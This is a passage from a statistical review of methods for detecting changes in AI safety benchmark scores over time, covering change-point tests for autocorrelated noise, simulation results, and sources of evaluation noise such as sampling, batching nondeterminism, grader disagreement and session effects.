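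AR(1) noise carries over from one side of a change to the other, so a program cannot simply minimize the loss on each side separately and add the results. AR1seg gets around this with an approximation, which causes its spurious changes. DeCAFS solves the problem exactly. After each measurement, it records the lowest loss so far for every possible current value of the mean.

To estimate ρ and the amount of drift, DeCAFS compares scores at several distances, from 1 to 15 steps apart in the simulations. Under drift, the variance of the differences grows in proportion to the distance, whereas under AR(1) noise it levels off, and does so later when ρ is higher. Between distances of 1 and 15, the variance grows 15-fold under pure drift, nearly 11-fold under AR(1) noise with ρ = 0.95, and 2-fold with ρ = 0.5 (own calculation). Romano and colleagues warn that strong drift and high autocorrelation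 are hard to distinguish, although they found that confusing them affects the estimated mean more than the detected changes.

Allowing for drift suits a service whose grader or traffic changes gradually. But if the model gradually becomes less safe, DeCAFS will treat the decline as drift and report no change. Drift also limits how much a longer series helps, since scores from long before the change are of little use for estimating the mean just before it.

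### Self-normalisation

Self-normalisation avoids estimating the long-run variance. Shao and Zhang (2010), in *Testing for Change Points in Time Series*, introduced a self-normalised change-point test. The numerator and denominator of its test statistic both scale with the long-run variance, so it cancels.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SNSeg*, give the formulas their software uses. For the mean, the analyst adds up the deviations from the overall average through the candidate date, then squares the total and divides by n to get the numerator. For the denominator, the analyst subtracts each side's own average and forms new running totals, from the start of the series up to the date and from the end back to it, then squares each running total, adds the squares and divides by n². Persistent errors push all these totals further from zero, so they enlarge both the numerator and the denominator.

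The table shows two invented series of eight scores, in percent unsafe, with the candidate date after the fourth (own calculation).

| Scores before | Scores after | Numerator | Denominator | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 7, 8 | 10, 11, 9, 10 | 2 | 2/64 | 64 |
| 7, 8, 8, 9 | 9, 10, 10, 11 | 2 | 6/64 | 21 |

Each side contains the same four values in both rows, so a standard test with a fixed σ would give the same result for both series. In the bottom row, low scores follow low scores and high scores follow high ones. The self-normalised statistic is a third as large there as in the top row, because this order suggests persistence.

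Subtracting each side's own average matters here too, because with deviations from the overall average, a real change would inflate the denominator along with the numerator. Zhang and Lavitas (2018), in *Unsupervised Self-Normalized Change-Point Testing for Time Series*, warn that applying self-normalisation directly can give nonmonotonic power, meaning a larger change can be harder to detect.

The denominator does not converge to the long-run variance as the series grows, so the test needs its own thresholds and loses some power. *Location-Adaptive Change-Point Testing for Time Series* (2021) finds that power can drop severely when the change comes early or late in the series, which is a serious drawback for anyone monitoring a recent release.

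The original test allows for at most one change. If a score rises and later returns to its old level, the second change hides the first by enlarging the running totals on one side of it. To avoid this, Zhao, Jiang and Shao (2021), in *Segmenting Time Series via Self-Normalization*, compute the statistic in many windows around each candidate date, so that some window contains only one change. Their method, SNCP, splits the series at the date with the largest value if that value passes the threshold, then repeats the search on both parts.

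The analyst must choose the smallest window. Sun and colleagues' default is 5% of the series on each side of the date. The test can miss changes that are closer together than that. In a series of 40 weekly scores, 5% is two scores, too few to estimate persistence.

A change in the model can also alter the noise. When the unsafe share rises from 8% to 10%, the variance from item sampling increases by 22% (own calculation). The test in *Nuisance Parameters Free Changepoint Detection in Non-stationary Series* (2018) allows for such changes in variance. It combines self-normalisation with the wild bootstrap, which finds thresholds by randomly reweighting the observed deviations.

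### Ranking the candidates first

Cho and Fryzlewicz's method, WCM.gSa, accounts for autocorrelation only after it has a short list of possible changes. It calculates the CUSUM statistic within many stretches of the series, of different lengths, and picks the date with the largest value. It then splits the series at that date and repeats the search on each part. This ranks the dates by contrast, the size of the CUSUM statistic.

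In a long series, real shifts should produce much larger contrasts than noise, so the ranked contrasts should drop sharply between the real changes and the noise. But the largest drop may only separate big changes from small ones, so the method keeps several of the largest drops, five by default. The changes ranked above each drop form a candidate set, and each set includes all the smaller ones.

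To choose among these sets, WCM.gSa uses the Schwarz criterion, which balances fit against complexity:

criterion = (n/2) × log(residual variance) + ξ × (number of changes + p)

Here p is the number of previous errors in the autoregressive model, ξ is the penalty for each addition to the model, and lower values of the criterion are better. The method starts with the largest set of changes. In each stretch where that set has more changes than the next smaller one, the method fits the levels and the autoregressive noise together, then compares the result with a fit with no change there. If the extra changes improve the criterion in every such stretch, the method accepts the set. Otherwise it moves to the next smaller one.

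The fit without a change reuses the autoregressive coefficients from the fit with changes. If the method re-estimated them, they would absorb part of the shift. In the worked case of a two-standard-deviation step in 40 independent scores, the residual variance is σ² with the step and 2σ² without it, with the autoregressive coefficient held at zero. Re-estimating the coefficient without the step would give about 0.5 and reduce the variance without the step to 1.5σ². The advantage of including the step, before penalties, would then shrink from 13.9 to 8.1 (own calculation, using long-series values). Cho and Fryzlewicz found that when a series had several real changes, a comparison using re-estimated coefficients often favoured no change at all.

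The proof that the method finds the right number of changes applies to long series in which noise fades quickly and any two changes are at least a fixed share of the series apart. The criterion also requires noise that an autoregressive model can describe. A dozen scores would be too few to produce a recognisable drop in the ranking, let alone to fit an autoregressive model on each stretch.

### What a known release date is worth

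If the errors are independent and the gap is the same size, an analyst who must search for the date of the change needs about 2.3 times as many scores to reach the threshold as one who knows the date (own calculation). Knowing the date also lets the analyst subtract the right averages before estimating ρ.

The advantage depends on naming one date before looking at the scores. If a company publishes 12 updates in a year and an analyst tests each one, a simple correction for 12 tests raises the threshold to 8.2, almost as high as in the search (own calculation). A gradual rollout also weakens the test. If the old model still answers all requests for the first four of the 20 weeks after the official date, the expected gap is a fifth smaller.

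When the date of a change is unknown, the analyst can only estimate it. Cho and Fryzlewicz applied WCM.gSa to 20 years of daily air pollution data from a London road. It found drops in nitrogen dioxide on 30 March 2019 and in total nitrogen oxides on 22 March. They link both drops to the city's Ultra Low Emission Zone, which opened on 8 April. A provider can make several changes within two weeks, so an error of that size could lead an analyst to blame the wrong one.

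A tester can know exactly when the scores shifted without knowing what caused the shift. If the tester replaces the grader on the day the new model is released, all earlier scores come from the old model and old grader, and all later scores come from the new model and new grader. No test on this series can separate the two effects, however well it handles autocorrelation. The tester needs other measurements, such as the old snapshot's score with the new grader. Suppose the unsafe share rises from 8.0% to 9.5%, and the old snapshot scores 9.2% with the new grader. Then 1.2 points of the rise come from the grader and only 0.3 from the model, before allowing for chance.

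If there is only one score before the release and one after it, none of these corrections is possible, and the analyst has to estimate the noise from other data, such as repeated runs of the same snapshot.

The table summarises what each method needs. The series lengths are rough judgements based on the calculations above and researchers' examples, not proven minimums.

| Method | Series length | Position or spacing of changes | Date | Number of changes |
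|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newey–West errors | Dozens of scores on each side, or hundreds if ρ is high | No other change in the scores compared | Known | One per comparison |
| CUSUM with raised threshold | Hundreds | Not near either end | Unknown | One |
| AR1seg | Hundreds | At least two scores apart | Unknown | Many |
| Differencing, then a standard test | Hundreds | Few changes for the length of the series | Unknown | Many |
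| DeCAFS | Hundreds | Most stretches much longer than 15 scores | Unknown | Many |
| Self-normalised test | About a hundred or more | Not near either end | Unknown | One |
| SNCP | Hundreds | At least 5% of the series apart by default | Unknown | Many |
| WCM.gSa | Around a thousand | Separated by a substantial share of the series | Unknown | Many |

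## Simulations: false detections and lost power

Researchers can't check how often a change-point test fails on real scores, because they don't know for certain whether the model changed. In a simulation, they generate the scores and decide whether the mean shifts, so they can count every false detection and missed change. All the published results in this section come from simulated data, not safety scores.

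### Autocorrelated series

Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022), in *Detecting A Single Change-point*, generated AR(1) noise with a constant mean at many values of ρ and searched each series for a change. They first used the threshold that gives a 5% false detection rate when errors are independent, and the rate rose substantially with ρ. They do not state the length of the series, although the rate depends on it. They also tested an inflated threshold, which kept the rate at or below 5% but relied on the true ρ, which analysts rarely know.

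Cho and Fryzlewicz compared methods that are not given the true autocorrelation. They simulated 13 kinds of series, each 1,000 times with changes and 1,000 times without. Besides WCM.gSa, DeCAFS and SNCP, they tested DepSMUCE, which estimates the long-run variance from differences between scores, and MACE, which compares averages in moving windows.

The first figure in each cell of the table is the share of series without a change in which the method reported one. The second is the share of series with changes in which it found the right number. SNCP and DepSMUCE were set to a false-detection rate of 5%.

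| Noise | Measurements | Real changes | WCM.gSa | DeCAFS | SNCP | DepSMUCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,000 | 5 | 0% / 99% | 1% / 98% | 3% / 90% | 1% / 90% |
| AR(1), ρ = 0.5 | 150 | 2 | 7% / 87% | 19% / 75% | 37% / 74% | 3% / 79% |
| AR(1), ρ = 0.5 | 2,000 | 15 | 0% / 98% | 2% / 97% | 4% / 81% | 2% / 17% |
| AR(1), ρ = 0.9 | 2,000 | 15 | 0% / 32% | 57% / 76% | 26% / 0.3% | 94% / 1% |
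| AR(1), ρ varying from 0.3 to 0.7 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.2% / 72% | 8% / 72% | 8% / 12% | 7% / 5% |

At ρ = 0.5, all four methods keep false detections below 5% in series of 2,000 measurements. In series of 150, SNCP reports a change in 37% of unchanged series, about seven times the intended rate. This is probably because its smallest default window at that length holds only seven or eight measurements on each side, too few to show how persistent the noise is.

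At ρ = 0.9, even 2,000 measurements are not enough for most methods. DepSMUCE underestimates the long-run variance and reports a change in 94% of unchanged series. DeCAFS does so in 57%, although its assumption of AR(1) noise is correct here. Its 76% success rate on series with changes is therefore of little use to an analyst who doesn't know whether there was a change. MACE, also set to 5%, has false-detection rates between 22% and 100% across the 13 designs, and 56% with independent noise.

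WCM.gSa has the best record on false detections. Much of its accuracy comes from considering only the largest drops in the ranked contrasts. When Cho and Fryzlewicz left this step out, the share of series in which the method found the right number of changes fell from 98% to 51% at ρ = 0.5 and from 32% to zero at ρ = 0.9.

### The price of correction

The two designs with 2,000 measurements differ only in ρ. In both, changes are 125 measurements apart and two to four standard deviations in size. By the effective-sample-size formula, each stretch of 125 measurements is equivalent to about 42 independent ones at ρ = 0.5 but fewer than seven at ρ = 0.9 (own calculation). WCM.gSa avoids false detections in both designs, but at ρ = 0.9 it finds too few changes in half of the runs.

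However, finding exactly 15 changes is a strict criterion. A method that found each change with 93% probability, independently of the others, would find all 15 in only about a third of runs (own calculation). An analyst interested in one particular update might therefore have a better than 32% chance of detecting it.

For a single change at a known date, the power lost by using a correct threshold is easy to calculate. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz show that detecting a change half as big takes roughly four times as many measurements. Autocorrelation makes every change look smaller relative to the noise, so keeping the same power requires either a larger change or a longer series. The table gives the required increase in each for long series with AR(1) noise (own calculation).

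| ρ | Change must be larger by a factor of | Or the series must be longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 19 |

If errors are independent, the company that scores its chatbot for 20 weeks before and 20 weeks after an update has an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.76 points. At ρ = 0.5, the same chance requires either a change of about 1.3 points or about 60 weeks of scores on each side of the update (own calculation). A model that became slightly less safe could be in use for more than a year before the company had enough data to detect the change.

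A longer series helps less with dating the change. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz found that the error in the estimated date depends mainly on the size of the change, because only measurements near the change help to date it.

An analyst can recover some power by accepting more false detections. In the design with ρ = 0.5 and 2,000 measurements, Cho and Fryzlewicz raised DepSMUCE's permitted false detection rate from 5% to 20%. The share of series with the right number of changes rose from 17% to 61%, while the actual false detection rate rose from 2% to 13%.

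A badly designed correction for autocorrelation can lose far more power than the noise makes unavoidable. Cho and Fryzlewicz tested the mistake described earlier, re-estimating the autocorrelation for the model without changes. In one design with five changes, a comparison that made this mistake selected the model with changes in 88% of runs when the candidate dates were exactly right, but in only 20% when the dates were off by about five measurements. Their own comparison selected that model in every run in both cases.

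### Small counts and extreme values

Besides being autocorrelated, scores can violate a test's assumption that noise is normal. For example, a company that grades a small sample of live answers every hour will often find no unsafe ones, so its hourly counts are far from normally distributed. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz simulated 1,000 series of 1,000 independent counts, with an average that rose from 0.075 to 0.125 halfway through. A test designed for counts detected the change in 50% of the series, while the usual test for normal noise, applied to transformed counts, detected it in 20%. Both had a false-detection rate of 5%. The normal test's statistic varies more near the ends of a series, so the test needs a higher threshold.

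Occasional extreme scores cause a similar problem. In *A General U-Statistic Framework for High-Dimensional Multiple Change-Point Analysis*, Liu and Liu (2026) simulated 600 measurements of 100 to 300 quantities at once, comparable to tracking many policy areas or test categories together, with errors that were independent over time. In 500 runs without a change, a moving-window test of the means gave false detections in 2% to 5.5% of runs with normal noise, depending on the settings, and in 1% or less with noise that often produces extreme values.

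That low rate came with a severe loss of power, because the extreme values had inflated the test's bootstrap threshold. With three real changes, windows of 60 measurements and moderately heavy-tailed noise, the test found the right number of changes in 19% of runs. A version that uses only whether each later value is higher or lower than each earlier one did so in 93%.

Liu and Liu also report that their procedure remains stable under moderate autocorrelation. This is surprising for the test of means, because their bootstrap gives each measurement an independent random weight and so omits the covariances between measurements. At ρ = 0.5, the resulting threshold should be too low by a factor of up to 1.7 (own calculation). Their result is therefore weak evidence that the method is reliable on strongly persistent scores.

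### Five to ten releases

The shortest series in Cho and Fryzlewicz's simulations has 150 measurements. By default, WCM.gSa requires at least 20 measurements between changes, and they reduced this to ten for a temperature record of 142 years. A product line with ten releases is too short for WCM.gSa to detect even one change under either setting.

An analyst with so few scores can still test for a change at a date chosen in advance. Suppose a developer adopted a new training method halfway through a product line, with one score per release. The ordinary t-test compares the average scores before and after that date, and estimates the noise from the spread of scores on each side. The table shows how often the test would report a change at the 5% level if the new method had no effect and the noise was AR(1) from one release to the next (own calculation, by numerical integration).

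| Releases on each side | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 10% | 14% | 21% |
| 5 | 5% | 12% | 20% | 36% |

These rates are higher than those calculated earlier for a known σ because the t-test uses an estimate of σ, and persistence makes that estimate too small.

Here ρ is the correlation between errors one release apart, not one week apart. If releases are months apart and the serving system is the main source of error, ρ may be close to zero and the t-test may be roughly right. If the tester keeps the same grader for three releases and then replaces it, the errors can be strongly correlated.

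Ten scores cannot settle which of these cases applies. A standard approximation for the average estimate of ρ, when the true value is ρ and there are n scores, is

average estimate ≈ ρ − (1 + 4ρ)/n

With ten scores, the estimated autocorrelation averages −0.1 if the errors are independent and 0.2 if the true autocorrelation ρ is 0.5. A single estimate typically differs from its average by about 0.3, which is as large as the gap between those two averages. At ρ = 0.5, the average estimate rises to 0.35 with 20 scores and 0.44 with 50 (own calculation). An analyst who corrects a ten-release series using the autocorrelation estimated from that series will therefore usually correct too little, and sometimes in the wrong direction.

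Power is poor even when errors are independent. For the t-test to have an 80% chance of detecting a change, the shift must be about 3.1 standard deviations with three releases on each side, or 2.0 with five. In the earlier example, a score based on 1,000 items had a total error of about 1.3 points, including session errors. For the same chance of detection there, the unsafe share would have to rise from 8% to about 12% with six releases in total, or to 10.7% with ten (own calculation).

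Tests that avoid assumptions about the shape of the noise do not solve the problem. With three scores before the change and three after it, a test based only on their order cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.1, even if every later score is higher than every earlier one, because 2 of the 20 possible arrangements are that extreme, one in each direction. With two scores before and three after, the minimum is 0.2. With five on each side, it falls to 0.008, but only if the errors are independent (own calculation).

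Five to ten releases are therefore too few to both estimate the noise and detect a change. If repeated runs of each snapshot in different sessions give the correct σ, and errors are independent between releases, the detectable rise falls from about 4 points to 3 with six releases, and from 2.7 to 2.3 with ten (own calculation). Repeated runs within a few days cannot show whether errors last from one release to the next, so the tester should also rerun old snapshots whenever a new one comes out.

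### The choice of noise model

The best method in one simulation can be the worst in another. In one of Cho and Fryzlewicz's designs, high errors tend to be followed by low ones, so they largely cancel in an average. SNCP found the right number of changes in every run of that design, but in only 0.3% of runs at ρ = 0.9. DepSMUCE reported a change in every series that had this kind of noise and no real change, but in only 2% of unchanged series with 2,000 measurements and ρ = 0.5.

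Simulations cannot show which of these noise models, if any, real safety scores follow. An analyst who has many repeated runs of an unchanged snapshot can estimate the noise from them, simulate series of the planned length, and choose a method that performs well on those series. Without such runs, it is safer to try several plausible values of ρ and check whether the conclusion changes.

In the simulations, every shift in the mean also counts as a real change, so even a method that made no errors in any of the 13 designs would report a shift caused by a new grader.

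## Repeated runs of an unchanged model

A tester can measure noise directly by running the same benchmark on the same snapshot several times. Researchers have done this on safety and other benchmarks, but mostly without spacing the runs over time or recording the session, so the results provide little evidence about errors that persist.

### Prediction noise and data noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the noise in a score into two parts. Prediction noise arises because a model gives different answers to the same question. Data noise arises because the benchmark contains these questions and not others. If p(i) is the probability of an unsafe answer to item i, and p is the average of those probabilities, then

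p(1 − p) = average of p(i)(1 − p(i)) + average of (p(i) − p)²

The left side is the total variance of a single verdict, the first term on the right is the prediction variance, and the second is the data variance. Dividing each by the number of items gives its contribution to the variance of the score.

Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 requests in the invented benchmark always get an unsafe answer, 100 get one half the time, and 870 never do. The unsafe share averages 8%. Prediction noise contributes 0.50 points to its standard error and data noise contributes 0.70, which combine to the 0.86. A tester who reruns the same requests sees only the variation from prediction noise. Averaging five runs reduces prediction noise to 0.22 points, but the total standard error falls only to 0.73 (own calculation).

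Separating prediction variance from data variance with only a few answers per item requires a correction. With two answers per item, the raw variance within items is on average only half the prediction variance, and the other half is counted as data variance. Wang multiplies the variance within items by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of answers per item, and subtracts the amount this adds from the data variance.

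Wang's measurements come from mathematics and programming benchmarks, not safety tests, and mostly concern differences between two models on the same questions. On MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per question, prediction noise was around twice the data noise. It was about six times the data noise on SWE-bench Verified, between training runs that started from the same model. Averaging many answers per question therefore helps a lot in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, which has 164 questions, it lowers the smallest significant difference from 8 points to between 2 and 4.

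The balance between prediction noise and data noise depends on temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks each token (a word or part of one). At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding). On CRUXEval, a test of code reasoning, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. In the invented benchmark, a model using greedy decoding might always answer 50 of the 100 borderline requests unsafely and the other 50 safely. Reruns would then agree perfectly, but the total standard error would still be 0.86 points (own calculation).

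### Items that resemble one another

Wang's formulas treat items as unrelated. When a benchmark contains groups of similar items, Anthropic recommends clustered standard errors, calculated on the unit that the benchmark's makers drew at random, such as a text passage with several questions. The usual formula is

variance of the score = (1/N²) × Σ (sum of the deviations in a group)²

where N is the number of items, a deviation is an item's result minus the overall average, and the outer sum runs over groups. The ordinary formula squares each deviation separately, which leaves out the covariance between items in the same group.

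If the 1,000 requests were 100 harmful goals, each worded in ten ways, and the wording never affected the verdict, the benchmark would effectively contain 100 items, and the standard error would be 2.7 points instead of 0.86. If the correlation between verdicts on the same goal were 0.5, the standard error would be 2.0 points (own calculation).

Clustering means that items resemble each other, whereas autocorrelation means that errors at different times do. A drifting grader can make scores strongly autocorrelated even if the benchmark's requests are unrelated, and a benchmark full of near-duplicates can still have independent errors from one run to the next. A clustered standard error from Monday's run estimates how much the score might change with a new set of goals, but it cannot show whether Friday's run will share Monday's error.

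### Refusals that change between runs

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) reports the largest repeated-run experiment on refusals discussed here. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Each model gave 20 answers per prompt, for a total of 70,080. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, classified each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one verdict across the 20 answers.

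A prompt counts as changed if just one of its 20 answers gets a different verdict from the rest, and the figure combines temperatures that a benchmark would normally keep separate. The table shows the share of prompts at each temperature that received more than one verdict across the five seeds.

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
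| 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

The three-way classification also adds changes that a safe-or-unsafe benchmark would not count. Across all 20 configurations, the average share of changed prompts falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial help counts as unsafe, and to 11.4% if it counts as safe.

The average score moves much less than individual verdicts do, because changes in opposite directions cancel. In the invented benchmark with 100 borderline requests, about 50 verdicts differ between two runs, but the unsafe share typically differs by only 0.7 points. If prompts vary independently, the refusal share for Larsen's Llama model would typically change between runs by at most about 0.4 points at temperature zero and 0.9 points at temperature 1.0 (own calculation).

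Changed verdicts don't cancel out when something shifts many verdicts in the same direction. Suppose a change in the serving system raises the chance of an unsafe answer to each borderline request from 50% to 60%. The unsafe share rises by one percentage point, twice the prediction noise of a single run. But about 50 verdicts differ between a run before the change and one after it, the same number as without the change (own calculation), so counting changed verdicts would not reveal the shift.

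Larsen's data contain a real case of this, because two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, graded the same 35,005 answers from two of the models. They disagreed on 11%. Llama labeled 2,520 answers as refusals that Haiku did not, and the reverse happened 203 times. The refusal share was 87.0% with Llama and 80.4% with Haiku (own calculation from Larsen's counts). A tester who switched from Llama to Haiku between releases would see a drop of more than six points with no change in the answers.

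### How other people's requests alter an answer

A model's output can vary between runs even at temperature zero, where there should be no random choices. Larsen's Llama model gave five identical texts for only 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 for only 17.6%. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains how this can happen.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the order of additions depends partly on the size of the batch. A different batch size therefore changes the last digits of the token probabilities. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is more probable, and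 the rest of the answer continues from the new token. Users cannot control the batch size, because it depends on how busy the server is.

Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout, but a test load that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar result for another serving program, where 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs before the fix and one after it.

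*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and type of processors affect outputs as well as batch size, especially for reasoning models, in which a small early difference can alter the whole chain of thought. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that even when every request was sent alone, answers differed depending on whether the server reused stored calculations from an earlier prompt with the same beginning. It also cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds that token probabilities near 0 or 1 are less sensitive to these effects, which fits the pattern of clear refusals staying the same while borderline ones change.

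For refusals, the effect of batching alone seems small. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters at temperature zero and different batch sizes. Under automated grading, 0.51% of safety verdicts changed. But when Kadadekar reviewed 63 candidate changes by hand, only 17 were genuine, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the grader had misread. Across 15 models, the rate from automated grading ranged from zero to 2.39%.

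The changes did not always balance out. In the 15-model test, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. In a separate test that mixed different kinds of requests in a batch, 28 of 31 changes were towards unsafe answers. That test found no overall effect on the score, but it could only have detected an effect of 4.7 points or more, which is larger than many differences between releases.

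Kadadekar also reran 55 answers that had changed before. With ordinary software, 22 verdicts changed again, but none did with software whose results don't depend on batch size. This is good evidence that batch size caused the changes in these small models, but it isn't evidence about large models spread over many processors.

Batching could also produce autocorrelated errors. Requests in the same run are handled under similar server load, which tends to follow the time of day and the day of the week. If a busy server pushes borderline answers in one direction, runs at similar hours will share an error. If every change went the same way, that error could reach 0.16 points at a genuine change rate of 0.16%, or 2.4 points at 2.39% (own calculation).

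### Graders that disagree with themselves

A model used as a judge has the same sources of variation as the model it grades. Larsen isolated the judge's variation by looking at prompts for which all five answers at temperature zero were identical. The judge, running at its default temperature of 1.0, still gave mixed verdicts for 9 of 154 such prompts with Qwen 2.5, but for only 1 of 643 with Llama.

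Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found the same default in a safety-testing program published by Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program did not set a temperature for its grader, so the provider applied 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts on some borderline items disagreed up to about half the time. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the disagreement, but one or two of seven borderline items still changed even when Tamba made the grader always choose the most probable token. These rates are for borderline items and would be much lower across a whole benchmark. They matter most when a single verdict decides whether a model passes.

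Some providers no longer let testers choose the temperature. Tamba notes that Anthropic has dropped the setting for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 rejects requests with a temperature of zero. Testers who use such models as graders have to average several verdicts instead of setting the temperature to zero.

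Averaging repeated grades works if the grader's errors are random. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 answers for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of its scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1.0, but the average scores tracked the intended levels of sycophancy equally well. Averaging does not remove a constant bias, such as the gap between Larsen's two judges.

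### Reruns of a whole audit

Some safety tests are conversations, which have more sources of noise. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) studied SimpleAudit in *When No Benchmark Exists*. In this tool, one model (the auditor) questions the tested model and another (the judge) grades the conversation from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer behaviour. The researchers ran eight Norwegian scenarios ten times for each combination of models, including models whose refusal behaviour had been removed.

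To compare the sources of variation, they used partial η² (eta squared), the variance a factor explains divided by that variance plus the unexplained variance. It was 0.52 for the tested model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. Among the ordinary, safety-trained models alone, the figures were 0.86, 0.73 and 0.69, so the choice of auditor or judge mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. Most comparisons between releases involve models of this kind.

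Gautam and colleagues also report that scores stabilise within ten runs, but arithmetic guarantees the improvement they measured. For safety-trained models, the score from a single run was typically 8.3 points from the ten-run average, and the average of nine runs was 0.9 points from it. Leaving one run out of ten always moves the average by one ninth of that run's distance from the ten-run average, and 8.3 divided by 9 is 0.9. A fairer measure is the standard error, which is how far a ten-run average would typically be from the average of endlessly many runs. If the noise is roughly normal and the 8.3 points refer to single scenarios, as the paper's appendix indicates, the standard error for one scenario is still about 3.5 points (own calculation).

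In a larger test with 36 scenarios, the 27-billion-parameter version of Borealis, a Norwegian model, scored 1.4 points higher than the 12-billion version. Single runs had standard deviations of 5.0 and 4.4 points, so the difference between the two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 2.1 points (own calculation). The apparent gain is well within the noise, and Gautam and colleagues are right to call it a plateau.

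Retraining also adds variation that reruns of a finished snapshot cannot show. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Part of that gap came from random choices during evaluation. The rest is a real difference between the two snapshots, so a change-point test that flagged it would be correct. But a developer who had also changed the training data would be wrong to attribute the whole difference to the data.

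### Repeats spaced over time

Runs made back to back share a session, so the spread between them can't be used to estimate session error or slow drift. Suppose prediction noise is 0.5 points, as in the invented benchmark, and each session adds an independent error with a standard deviation of one point. Judging by the spread between runs, the average of ten runs in one session would seem to have a standard error of 0.16 points, but its real standard error would be about 1.0 point. Ten runs on ten different days would vary more, but the standard error of their average would be only 0.35 points, and it could be estimated correctly from their spread (own calculation). In both cases, the choice of items adds data noise to these errors.

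A better design measures the same snapshot in many sessions, spaced over days or weeks, with at least two complete runs in each. For example, a tester could hold 30 sessions, one every second day, at random hours so that server load varies between them. The items, prompts and grader stay fixed. For each answer, the tester records the session, the time, the snapshot's identifier, the grader's version and the software settings. The grader also grades the same stored answers in every session, so that the tester can check whether its grading has changed.

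Two runs in the same session differ only because of prediction noise and the grader's random errors, so half their average squared difference estimates the variance within sessions, W. The averages of two-run sessions have a variance of S + W/2, where S is the variance of the session errors. In the example above, W is 0.25, so a variance of 1.125 in the session averages would give an S of 1.0 (own calculation). A tester who ran the benchmark only once per session could not separate S from W without using the answers to individual items.

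The correlation between one session's average and the next then indicates whether errors persist. Thirty sessions would place the typical session error between about 0.8 and 1.35 times its estimate, but the estimated correlation would have a standard error of about 0.18, so a true value of 0.3 would be hard to tell from zero (own calculation). About 100 sessions would reduce that standard error to 0.1.

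The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* offers a suitable way to analyse such data. It is a framework for multilevel models, which estimate variation at several layers at once, such as repeated answers within items, items within subdomains and subdomains within domains. In one comparison of two models, ordinary t-tests reported significant differences in places where the multilevel analysis found no meaningful ones. The institute's published examples have no layer for sessions, but adding one is straightforward:

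log-odds of an unsafe answer = overall level + item effect + session effect

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of an unsafe answer to the probability of a safe one. Every session contains every item, so the analyst can estimate item effects separately from session effects. The analyst can also account for clustering by adding an effect for each group of related items. To allow for autocorrelation, the analyst lets each session effect depend on the previous one, as in AR(1) noise, and estimates ρ together with the other quantities.

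## Monitoring deployed models: is the noise autocorrelated?

Several groups have monitored deployed models for weeks or months, long enough to reveal errors that persist between measurements, but nearly all of them measured something other than safety.

### One physics problem every three hours

The GPT-4o series that Tschisgale and Wulff collected is the longest run of scores from one snapshot discussed here. The problem comes from the German Physics Olympiad and asks which of four statements about two batteries and two light bulbs are correct, and only one is. Each answer earned a quarter of a point for every statement it classified correctly, so scores ran from 0 to 1. The 6,930 answers averaged 0.632, with a standard deviation of 0.26.

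A regression with Newey–West errors showed no drift over the three months. Tschisgale and Wulff then looked for cycles with Fourier analysis, which splits a series into regular waves and measures the power of each, roughly its squared height. They set a threshold for each frequency by shuffling the series 1,000 times and finding the power that only 5% of the shuffled series exceeded. Six frequencies exceeded their thresholds. Tschisgale and Wulff report that these account for 20.3% of the variance in the ten-answer averages and together move the score by up to 0.139, or 14% of the scale.

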